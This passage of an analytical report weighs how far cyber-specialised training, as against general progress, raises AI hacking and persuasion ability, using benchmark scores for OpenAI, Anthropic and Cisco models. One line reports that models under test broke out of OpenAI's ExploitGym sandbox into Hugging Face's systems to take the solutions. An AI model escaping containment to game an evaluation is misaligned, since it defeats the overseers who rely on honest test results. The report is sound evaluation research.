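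The study's judgement of absolute danger is also out of date. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues placed every model they had tested below OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity. OpenAI now rates GPT-5.6 Sol as High and has found that Astra meets the definition of Critical. This doesn't change how gpt-oss and o3 compared, but the scores of zero on the cyber ranges are not a reliable guide to what current models can do.

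### A small security model against larger general ones

In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) at Cisco specialised a model much more thoroughly. They started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, that Cisco had already pretrained further on 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of cybersecurity text. They then trained it on about two million worked examples, just over a quarter of them about security. Finally, they applied reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and about 40% of these tasks concerned security.

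The table shows five of the ten cybersecurity benchmarks used to test the resulting model, Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning. In the first two, the model must match a known software flaw to the general type of weakness behind it. The second uses recent flaws that the model had not seen in training.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B (general) | Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning (specialised) | Llama-3.3-70B (general) | GPT-5 (general) |
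|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying known flaws | 53.1% | 75.3% | 68.4% | 72.8% |
| Classifying recent flaws | 47.3% | 70.4% | 60.7% | 70.1% |
| Questions on cyber threats | 60.7% | 69.1% | 69.2% | 81.9% |
| Multi-step security reasoning | 33.5% | 41.1% | 50.7% | 64.3% |
| Broad security knowledge | 74.9% | 72.5% | 84.2% | 88.8% |

Specialised training raised scores on the two classification tests more than a ninefold increase in model size did. The small specialised model scored 22 and 23 points higher than the ordinary chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored only 15 and 13 points higher. The specialised model also beat GPT-5 on the first test and matched it on the second, to within the variation between repeated runs.

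The advantage disappeared on broader tests. GPT-5 outscored Foundation-Sec on eight of the ten benchmarks, and the larger Llama outscored it on seven. Foundation-Sec also did slightly worse than the ordinary chat version of the small Llama on broad security knowledge. This is probably because sorting flaws into standard categories is a narrow skill that examples can teach, whereas reasoning across several facts depends more on general ability, and broad knowledge depends more on how much a model can store.

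The comparison with the small Llama probably overstates the value of the security training itself. The two million examples included mathematics, coding and science, and the researchers generated them with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to reason. Foundation-Sec scored higher than Qwen-3-8B, a general reasoning model of the same size, on five of the ten tests and lower on the other five. Its two largest leads were on the classification tests.

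All ten benchmarks test knowledge, classification or analysis, and none involves breaking into a system. The results show that a cheap specialised model can match an expensive general one on a narrow task. An attack combines many such tasks with planning and persistence, and gpt-oss improved little at planning and persistence with extra training.

### Persuasion as a counter-case

Research on political persuasion provides some of the best evidence that specialised methods can matter more than a model's size. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it with an AI model set up to change their minds, and rated it again. The effect is the difference in average agreement, in percentage points, between these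 participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

The researchers varied the model's size, training and instructions. They tried two kinds of training for persuasion. In the first, a model learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. In the second, a separate "reward model" learned to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. The persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the reward model picked one.

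| Change | Added persuasive effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in pretraining, all models | 1.59 |
| The same, only among models with identical post-training | 1.83 |
| Imitation of persuasive conversations, Llama models | 0.26 (not statistically significant) |
| Reward model, Llama models | 2.32 |
| Reward model, models from leading developers | 0.63 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
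| GPT-4o of March 2025 compared with GPT-4o of August 2024 | 3.50 |

In the Llama models, the reward model added as much persuasiveness as one would expect from roughly 20 to 30 times more computing power. It raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B from about 6 points to about 9, making that model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which used an estimated 50 times as much computing power in pretraining. Telling a model to argue from facts and evidence produced nearly the same gain as the reward model, with almost no extra effort.

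A weaker model caught up with a stronger general one, apparently the reverse of the gpt-oss result, but it had specialised help from a large model. The small model wrote replies, and a reward model chose among them. That reward model was a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI's service had trained further on 56,283 conversations. Training the small model itself to imitate good conversations had no clear effect.

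The reward model also helped less as the models got better, adding only 0.63 points for models from leading developers. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models give more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. If so, better general post-training would reduce the gain from this form of specialisation and narrow the gap between general and specialised persuaders.

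The largest gain in the table was between two versions of GPT-4o, which are thought to be the same size and differ in their post-training. OpenAI has not described that post-training in detail, and it may have had nothing to do with persuasion. The study shows that post-training can matter more than scale, but it does not establish that specialised training beats general improvement, because general models also improve through post-training.

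Still, general ability probably improves persuasion less than it improves hacking. A conversation can survive mistakes better than an attack, which a single failed step can ruin. Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and that instructions and training worked largely by getting models to make more such claims. Even a modest model can produce many claims. There may also be a limit to how far anyone can shift a person's opinion in one sitting, which would leave little room for a very capable model to do better.

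The techniques reduced accuracy. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, compared with 78% under other instructions.

### General models against expert persuaders

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested whether general models could persuade people better than skilled humans could, without any special training. Its four experiments ran between October 2025 and May 2026 and included 18,978 conversations. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers gave them written instructions to argue from information and report no further training for persuasion. The contents of the developers' original post-training are unknown.

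In most groups, the human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models shifted opinion by 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public, and by 5.6 points more than the best performers from a persuasion tournament. The models also beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. The debaters had voted on which issues to argue and spent about eight hours on paid research. When 43 of them returned after coaching, with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place, they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

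The AI models led mostly because they wrote more and replied faster. They wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to human message length and reply speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than the coached debaters. A general model given only instructions can therefore persuade people better than an expert in text conversations when its length and speed are not limited.

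The same held for behaviour in a small test with real money. Each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6, with instructions suited to fundraising, increased donations by 21.3 pence per person compared with a control conversation, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased them by 6.6 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the models nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

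These experiments show that general models outperformed human experts, but they don't show whether general models would outperform specialised ones. None of the AI persuaders had the kind of reward model that helped Llama in 2025, so a specialised system might have done better. That possibility evidently concerns the researchers, who published only 24 example conversations, partly because someone could use transcripts labelled with their persuasive effect to train persuasion models.

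### Why open weights matter

Cisco could build Foundation-Sec because Llama's weights were public, and people with harmful aims can adapt open-weight models in the same way. Even if a developer leaves hacking exercises out of an open-weight model's training, anyone with the data, skill and computing power can add them later, and the developer cannot take the model back. Outsiders cannot easily add such training to a closed model. An open-weight model should therefore be judged by what it could do after specialised training, which Wallace and colleagues tried to estimate.

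How much such a person could do depends on how good open-weight models are to begin with. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single capability index. On this index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap is 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI earlier estimated the lag at three months.

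The lag between closed and open-weight models is longer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported on 16 October 2026 that the best open-weight model on its cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

Both figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones that developers cannot train for, and argues that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's overall figure, the lag would be closer to eight months than four. The post also notes that testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse than the originals, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

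These lags mostly compare models as their developers released them, so they exclude any gains an outsider could make through further training. Such training barely improved gpt-oss at hacking, and an attacker would have done better to wait for a stronger general model. For classifying software flaws, Cisco's training improved results more than switching to a model nine times the size, and waiting would have taken longer. On similar tasks, an open-weight model with specialised training could match a closed general model well before the measured lag had passed.

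Wallace and colleagues defended the release of gpt-oss partly by arguing that it added little to what other open-weight models could already do. They also warned against relying on that comparison alone. Each new open-weight model may be only slightly more dangerous than the last, so every release could look acceptable even as the models eventually reach High or Critical levels.

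## General and cyber versions of the same model compared

The gpt-oss experiment gave hacking exercises to a fairly weak model, so it didn't show how much they would add to a strong one. OpenAI has since trained cyber versions of its leading general models. On 10 August 2026 it released GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it built by training GPT-5.6 Sol further. It released the general model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* describes GPT-6 Cyber as a version of Astra.

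Each cyber version starts as a copy of a general model, so any difference between the two comes from the extra training. The releases are therefore a natural experiment, but an imperfect one, because OpenAI had several aims for that training. It wanted GPT-5.6-Cyber to be better at certain tasks and refuse fewer requests. It also trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay "within the scope that researchers set", according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*.

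### What ExploitGym measures

All four models have scores on ExploitGym (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working exploit. It contains 898 flaws from real software, including 520 from ordinary programs, 185 from V8 (the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript) and 193 from the Linux kernel (the core of that operating system).

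For each flaw, the model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The model gets credit only if it runs code with privileges it should not have and uses them to read a secret text. An AI judge checks that the model used the flaw it was given and not an easier one nearby.

By default, the tasks leave out standard protections that real software has. When Wang and colleagues switched these protections on and retried the 120 tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved, the model solved only 21. On the other hand, some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, since not every task has a known working exploit. A score of 50% therefore doesn't mean a model could break into half of all systems with a known flaw.

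### Astra overtakes GPT-5.6-Cyber

Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports OpenAI's scores for the two general models, and Help Net Security reports OpenAI's scores for the two cyber versions. The last column gives these scores as log-odds.

| Model | Type | ExploitGym score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General | 30.3% | −0.83 |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Specialised | 32.1% | −0.75 |
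| GPT-6 Astra | General | 42.4% | −0.31 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Specialised | 48.5% | −0.06 |

The text of OpenAI's documents confirms part of this order. OpenAI wrote in August that GPT-5.6-Cyber outperformed Sol on ExploitGym, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra also outperformed Sol on that benchmark.

Cyber training raised the score by 1.8 points for GPT-5.6 and 6.1 points for GPT-6, multiplying the odds of success by about 1.09 and 1.28 respectively. Moving from Sol to Astra, the next general model, raised the score by 12.1 points and multiplied the odds by about 1.69. Astra therefore scored 10.3 points higher than GPT-5.6-Cyber.

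The newer general model reached the older cyber model's level, but the gap between the general and cyber versions of the same generation grew. The score rose by 16.4 points from GPT-5.6-Cyber to GPT-6 Cyber, 4.3 points more than it rose between the general models.

Chance could account for some of this. If OpenAI tried each task once, in the 869-task version of ExploitGym that it used for Astra, the first specialisation gain, 1.8 points, is about 16 tasks. A rough calculation that treats all the runs as independent gives each specialisation gain a standard error (the typical error due to chance) of a little over 2 points. Chance could therefore easily explain the 1.8-point gain but not the 12.1-point gain. It may also explain the 4.3-point growth in the gap, which is only about 1.3 times its own standard error. The true standard errors are probably somewhat smaller, because all the models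 faced the same tasks.

Impossible tasks also affect the log-odds. If only 60% of the tasks can be solved and scores are measured against that ceiling, the specialisation gains become 0.12 and 0.56, and the generation gain becomes 0.86. Astra still scores higher than GPT-5.6-Cyber, but GPT-6 Cyber's lead over Astra looks much larger.

Astra, the stronger general model, came out 24 days after GPT-5.6-Cyber but already existed when GPT-5.6-Cyber was released, so the gap is a poor measure of how long general progress takes to replace specialised training. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that, a few days before releasing GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI had announced a delay to Astra because of its hacking abilities in safety tests.

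### Whether the test conditions matched

OpenAI's earlier set-up for ExploitGym let models install software packages through an internal server. In July, OpenAI found that models taking the test had broken out of that set-up and into Hugging Face's systems to get the solutions. By August, it was using a new version in more tightly isolated environments. For Astra, it used an updated official version that stayed offline. It limited how much text a model could produce but set no time limit, whereas Wang and colleagues had allowed two hours per task.

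Such changes can affect scores more than specialised training does. GPT-5.5 solved 13.4% of the tasks when Wang and colleagues tested it in May. In June OpenAI reported 25.95% for the same model, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. For Sol, the security company Penligent cites 33.7% from OpenAI's launch figures for a longer run, while OpenAI later gave 30.3% alongside Astra. That 3.4-point difference is nearly twice the specialisation gain for GPT-5.6.

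The generation gain is the most reliable of the three figures, because OpenAI published the scores for Sol and Astra together. In November, The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* listed 48.5%, 42.4% and 32.1% side by side. Astra's score was the same as in September, which suggests that the test had not changed again, although OpenAI could have reused the old score. The 1.8-point gain is the least reliable, since it subtracts a score reported in September from one reported in November. An error of a few points could erase or triple this gain, but it would not eliminate Astra's 10.3-point lead over GPT-5.6-Cyber.

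### GPT-5.5 and its cyber version

In June, OpenAI released the full version of an earlier cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. It scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, 13.55 percentage points above GPT-5.5. In log-odds the gain is 0.62, larger than either of the later specialisation gains and the generation gain from Sol to Astra. With this pair included, the specialisation gain went from about 14 points to 2 and then to 6, with no consistent trend.

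On these figures, the next general model, Sol, also scored below GPT-5.5-Cyber, with 33.7% at launch compared with 39.5%. Only Astra, one release later, scored higher than GPT-5.5-Cyber.

But GPT-5.5-Cyber's 39.5% is probably not comparable with the later scores. OpenAI reported in August that GPT-5.6-Cyber outperformed GPT-5.5-Cyber on its new version of the test. If GPT-5.6-Cyber's 32.1% comes from that version or one like it, GPT-5.5-Cyber must have scored below 32.1% there, a drop of more than 7 points for an unchanged model. The new set-up may have removed shortcuts that the old one allowed, or placed tighter limits on the models. Either way, the published percentages don't show whether Sol would have beaten GPT-5.5-Cyber under equal conditions.

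OpenAI found that Sol did beat GPT-5.5-Cyber on a different test, as did GPT-5.6-Cyber. In this test, a model searches a body of code that has a known vulnerability and earns points for serious findings, a working demonstration and a good written report. This is a second case of a general model passing the previous specialist within one release, though part of the score rewards clear writing, which general training should improve.

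### Skill and permissiveness

A cyber version can outscore a general model because it is more skilled or because it refuses fewer requests. A model that refuses a task scores zero on it, regardless of its ability.

Developers use separate filters, called classifiers, to block dangerous requests, and they also train the model to refuse them. OpenAI switched off its filters when it used ExploitGym to estimate maximum ability, but that doesn't undo the model's training to refuse. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 refused 36 of the 898 tasks even though OpenAI had lifted its filters. With the default filters on, GPT-5.5 failed every task, and in 88.2% of cases the filters stopped it before it used any tools.

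GPT-5.4 solved 54 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120. Even if GPT-5.4 had solved all 36 tasks it refused, it would have reached only 90, so refusals alone don't explain the gain between generations. If GPT-5.5 refused a similar 4% of tasks in June, more permissiveness could account for at most about 4 of the 13.55 points by which GPT-5.5-Cyber beat it.

The first GPT-5.5-Cyber, a preview that OpenAI announced in May, seems to have differed from GPT-5.5 only in being more permissive. *OpenAI gives security researchers a model that actually hacks*, an article on the minor news site Tokenfeed, says OpenAI described the preview as no smarter than GPT-5.5, just less reluctant. The full version in June also did better on two other tests, by 3.8 points on CyberGym and 6.7 on SEC-bench Pro, according to Neowin. Together with the ExploitGym result, these gains suggest that OpenAI had added some skill by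 then.

GPT-5.6-Cyber changed far more in permissiveness than in skill. OpenAI measured how often its models respond to requests for advanced work such as developing exploits or getting past a login:

| Model | Share of requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with system-level safeguards removed for approved defenders | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

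Almost all of Sol's refusals on this test came from the model itself, since removing the outer safeguards raised its rate by only half a point. Yet Sol solved about 30% of ExploitGym, so it evidently doesn't refuse most of the tasks there. Whether it refuses probably depends on a request's wording and apparent purpose. Any refusals on ExploitGym would inflate the specialised model's lead, so the true gain in skill may be less than 1.8 points. However, GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to reason at greater length than Sol, so an output limit like the one OpenAI set for Astra would hold it back more and understate the gain.

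GPT-5.6-Cyber had mixed results on OpenAI's other skill tests. It did better than Sol at finding new vulnerabilities and judging their severity, which OpenAI attributed to specialised training. It did worse on the test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, apparently because its reports were sometimes short. It also trailed Sol on ExploitBench, which uses V8 flaws, leaves more protections on and gives the model less information. Doubling the step limit from 300 to 600 narrowed that gap. OpenAI said the model had improved on some specialised tasks "that we directly trained for". Training had a similar effect on the small Cisco model, helping on narrow tasks and doing little elsewhere.

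GPT-6 Cyber appears to have gained more skill. Help Net Security reports that, according to OpenAI, it outperformed Astra on most cybersecurity tasks, including those that Astra attempted without refusing. Comparing only attempted tasks removes most of the effect of permissiveness, but not all, because a model can also hold back partway through a task.

The 6.1-point gain on ExploitGym could also come from following instructions more closely, without any improvement in breaking into software. The benchmark counts only exploits that use the assigned flaw. In May, GPT-5.5 read the secret text in 210 tasks but used the assigned flaw in only 120 of them. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to respect limits on which systems it may attack, which could plausibly have also made it more likely to use the assigned flaw. Comparing how often each model read the secret text by any route would help show whether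 this explains the gain.

### The other comparisons for GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Cyber on websites and web applications. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) gives its recall, the share of the vulnerabilities present that a model finds, as 40.3%, compared with 32% for Astra. According to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*, the models had no access to the source code. The 8.3-point gain is 0.36 in log-odds, somewhat more than the gain on ExploitGym. This is consistent with a real difference in skill, but refusals may account for some of it, because OpenAI gave testing live systems for weaknesses as an example of a request that Sol declines even without its outer safeguards. Recall also ignores false alarms, so a model that reports more suspected flaws can score higher without being more accurate.

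The widest gap is on RemoteExploitBench, which involves business software such as GitLab and Jenkins, but it is the least informative about ability because Astra refused every task. GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, failing only one, so there were probably about 20 in all. Astra completed none, refusing even with the looser safeguards that approved defenders get. Its score doesn't show that it lacks the skill, and it probably has the skill, since OpenAI found that it meets the Critical definition.

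GPT-6 Cyber developed working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. On the same testing system, GPT-5.6 Sol did so for 166. This nearly sixfold increase reflects both a newer model generation and cyber specialisation, and Sol's refusals may have widened it further. On ExploitGym, GPT-6 Cyber scored 18.2 points higher than Sol, but Astra already scored 12.1 points higher than Sol before any cyber version of Astra existed. The kernel gain may divide in a similar way, but confirming this would require a count for Astra on the same system.

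Outside evidence supports the generation gain better than the specialisation gain. Irregular, a security testing company that worked with OpenAI, ran Sol and Astra on 226 challenges built from real systems. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol solved 34 (15%) and Astra solved 86 (38%). That is a gain of 1.24 in log-odds, more than twice the gain on ExploitGym.

Astra also reached 100% on ExploitBench, the test on which GPT-5.6-Cyber had scored below even Sol. OpenAI warns that this score may be inflated, because Astra may have learned about old vulnerabilities during training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling another. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from vulnerabilities disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on that version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog, and OpenAI reports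 that Astra produced full exploits much more often than Sol did. Either better general reasoning or more practice at hacking could explain that improvement, but memory of the vulnerabilities can't.

### What "general" means for Astra

OpenAI built GPT-6 Cyber from Astra, so GPT-6 Cyber would have scored lower than Astra only if the extra training had made it worse. GPT-5.6-Cyber was built from an older model that OpenAI was about to replace. A specialised system built differently, with its own data or tools, might keep its lead for longer. All the scores for the cyber versions come from OpenAI, which sells them. Other developers may gain more or less from specialised training than OpenAI did.

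The next test of the pattern is whether a later general model passes GPT-6 Cyber's 48.5% on ExploitGym. The obvious candidate is GPT-6.2 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that it broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts. OpenAI does not appear to have published an ExploitGym score for it. To pass GPT-6 Cyber, it would need to score just over 6 points higher than the earlier Astra, about half of that model's gain over Sol.

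Even if a general model overtook a cyber model a second time, the cause would still be uncertain. Astra is general in the weakest of the three senses described at the start, in that OpenAI did not sell it as a cyber model. The system card describes its training only broadly, as diverse data followed by reinforcement learning, and does not rule out hacking exercises. By August, OpenAI had used such exercises on GPT-5.6-Cyber. If it also used them in Astra's ordinary post-training, Astra overtook the specialised model partly because it received the same specialised training.

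## Releases from which domain training or data was withheld

Anthropic has said more about the training of some of its general models than OpenAI has about Astra's. In 2026, Anthropic tried to limit the hacking skill of Claude Opus 4.7, and it reportedly left cyber tasks out of the training of the next two models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

### Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April 2026, soon after limiting a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected partners because of its hacking ability. According to ITPro, Anthropic wrote that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities" during training, meaning it tried to lower the model's hacking skill without lowering its other skills. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of Anthropic's test results, Zvi Mowshowitz judged the model about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6 and better overall.

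This is the result we would expect if the attempt had worked, since hacking skill normally rises with general ability. But one release is weak evidence, and the skill might have stayed level anyway. To find out, Anthropic would have to train a second Opus 4.7 without the attempt and compare the two.

Opus 4.8 followed on 28 May and Opus 5 on 24 July. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic deliberately withheld cyber-focused training from both. If so, such training can't explain why Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8. Comparing the two would therefore give a better measure of the gain between generations than comparing OpenAI's Sol and Astra.

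### What Opus 5 gained without cyber tasks

Anthropic ran Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 on several of the same tests with their safeguards switched off. In OSS-Fuzz, an internal test, the model searches open-source software for a flaw without target-specific hints, then tries to turn the flaw into something an attacker could use. In Firefox 147, the model receives known crashes in an old version of the browser and must write a working exploit, without the browser's outer layers of protection in place. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine and counts how many of 16 steps towards full control the model completes. CyScenarioBench, built by Irregular, simulates multi-stage attacks on networks with defensive monitoring and simulated employees.

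The last column of the table shows how far Opus 5 moved from Opus 4.8's score towards Mythos 5's.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| Firefox 147, at least partial progress | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 87% |
| Firefox 147, working exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
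| ExploitBench, average steps out of 16 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 | 87% |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| CyScenarioBench, challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

In 57 days, the Opus line went from 22 working Firefox exploits in 250 attempts to 131, and from almost no complete V8 exploits to about one in every four attempts. If Anthropic's account of the training is right, general improvement alone can greatly improve hacking skill.

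Newer models are usually more capable, but Claude Sonnet 5 came out after Opus 4.8 and is less capable. Comparing them therefore helps separate the effect of general ability from that of release date. Anthropic makes much the same claim about the training of both models. Sonnet 5 did worse at hacking, producing no complete V8 exploits and solving 3.3% of CyScenarioBench.

Opus 5 nearly matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws and making partial progress, but it closed less of the gap on complete exploits and whole operations. We would see this pattern in the ten-step attack described earlier if general training made a model better at most of the steps but left it weak at one or two.

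Mythos 5 is also a demanding comparison because it was only weeks old. Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview since 7 April. R&D World's *How Opus 4.8 compares to Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5* reports, from Anthropic's documents, that Mythos Preview produced working exploits on 70.8% of Firefox attempts and had some success on 76.7% of OSS-Fuzz targets. Opus 5 passed the OSS-Fuzz figure three and a half months later but fell 18 points short on Firefox.

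Opus 5 was probably also weaker than Mythos Preview on CyScenarioBench. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists earlier scores of 16.6% for Opus 4.8, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5. These aren't directly comparable with the scores in the table, which come from Anthropic's newer selection of nine challenges, where Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 both scored higher. If Mythos Preview kept the same relative position between those two models, it would score about 39% on the newer selection, compared with 33.7% for Opus 5. However, Opus 5 did about as well as both Mythos models on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks.

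### How much Anthropic withheld

Anthropic says it "did not deliberately train" Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, which doesn't rule out training on security bugs that came up in ordinary programming exercises. Anthropic also used synthetic data generated by other models, which it doesn't name. If any of those models had been trained on hacking, Opus 5 could have picked up some of their skill from that data.

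Some of the gain could also come from memory. Opus 5's knowledge runs to May 2026, and Mozilla had already fixed the flaws used in the Firefox test in the browser's next version, so the training data may include public discussion of them. OpenAI found this problem with Astra on an older set of V8 flaws. Memory is less likely to help on CyScenarioBench, because Irregular wrote its scenarios from scratch and keeps them private. Opus 5 gained 9.3 points there, one of the smallest gains in the table. That may mean that memory inflated the other gains, or only that long operations are harder than single exploits.

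### Why Opus 5 trails Mythos 5

Opus 5 is about as capable as Mythos 5 in general, so whatever held Opus 5 back affected exploits much more than other work. Anthropic rates the two as comparable at AI research and development. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 scores 162.1 on Anthropic's index of general capability, while Claude Fable 5, which is the same model as Mythos 5, scores 161. In one test of protein design, Opus 5 scored 42.4% and Mythos 5 scored 40.4% (Anthropic, 2026).

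SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic presents Opus 5's weakness as deliberate, the result of avoiding offensive cyber tasks in training. If that is why Opus 5 trails Mythos 5, then Mythos 5 was presumably trained on such tasks.

Mowshowitz accepts that the missing training played a part, but suspects that model size also matters. He thinks a larger model gains more on the hardest and most dangerous tasks than on everyday ones. A general index of mostly ordinary tests might not show this. The ExploitGym results fit his view, since Opus 5 stayed close to Mythos 5 when each had two hours per task but fell behind when they had six. Less training could also explain those results, if it made Opus 5 run out of approaches sooner.

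Separating the two explanations would require a model as large as Mythos 5 without cyber training, or one the size of Opus 5 with it. Mowshowitz predicts that keeping models small and leaving out the training "won't work for long" as a way to limit hacking skill, though it can give defenders some time. The table supports the direction of his prediction but provides less evidence about the timing, because Opus 5 still produced under a third as many complete OSS-Fuzz exploits as Mythos 5.

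### Opus 5.5

In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, which it says substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests it reported, including ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym. Opus 5.5 came out later that month, 60 days after Opus 5. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the Opus 5.5 system card.

Opus 5.5 can't count as a model from which Anthropic withheld training, because Anthropic's summaries of the model don't say that cyber tasks were left out. Anthropic does say this in its summary of Opus 5's system card, but the summary for Opus 5.5 gives cyber results without such a statement. On its Transparency Hub, a site that condenses its reports on each model, Anthropic says only that it trained Opus 5.5 on large, diverse datasets and then put it through "substantial post-training". If Anthropic had left out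 cyber tasks, Opus 5.5 would be the strongest known case of a general model catching up with a more capable class without specialised training.

The scores give some reason to suspect that the training changed. Opus 5 matched the Mythos model of the time in general ability but was worse at building exploits. Opus 5.5 performs at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), and shows no such weakness in hacking. If Opus 5 was weaker because its training lacked cyber tasks, putting them back would have been an obvious way to remove the weakness.

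General progress could also explain the change. A model that already completes most of the steps in an attack needs only slightly more reliability to finish far more attacks. Part of the change may also reflect fewer refusals, since Opus 5.5 refused 81.0% of harmful requests in a test of coding agents, compared with 88.5% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic could settle the matter by stating whether it trained Opus 5.5 on cyber tasks.

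### The dispute over how Anthropic trained Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said that it had not explicitly trained the model's hacking skills and that these had emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The Decoder reports that after OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, the institute also described such skills as increasingly a by-product of general progress.

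The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks it more likely that Mythos Preview was the first model to receive serious reinforcement learning on cyberattacks. He calls this "obviously highly speculative" and says he has no inside information. He also writes that he could not find an explicit statement of where the skills came from, so he does not address Anthropic's denial.

He first argues that hacking is well suited to this kind of training because success is easy to check and there is an enormous amount of open-source software to practise on. Anthropic already had the practice environments it used to train coding agents, and it had experience setting up hacking tasks from its safety tests. Turning those tests into training exercises would have taken little extra work.

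He also cites the pattern of scores, arguing that pretraining a larger model brings broad but modest gains, while a sharp gain in one skill usually means that the developer trained for it, as happened with mathematics and programming contests. Mythos Preview made huge gains in hacking, substantial ones in software engineering and smaller ones in most other areas.

In figures collected by R&D World, the gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 was uneven across tests. Mythos Preview scored 158.3 on Anthropic's general index and Opus 4.8 scored 155.5, and the two almost tied on a test of graduate-level science. But Mythos Preview produced Firefox exploits about eight times as often as Opus 4.8.

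This comparison somewhat overstates the support for Millidge's case. Anthropic reportedly withheld cyber training from Opus 4.8, so its hacking score may be low for a model of its ability. Both models also scored near 94% on the science test, where even a large difference in skill would produce only a small difference in scores. As with the ten-step attack, an even jump in ability can produce an uneven jump in scores.

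#### What later models add

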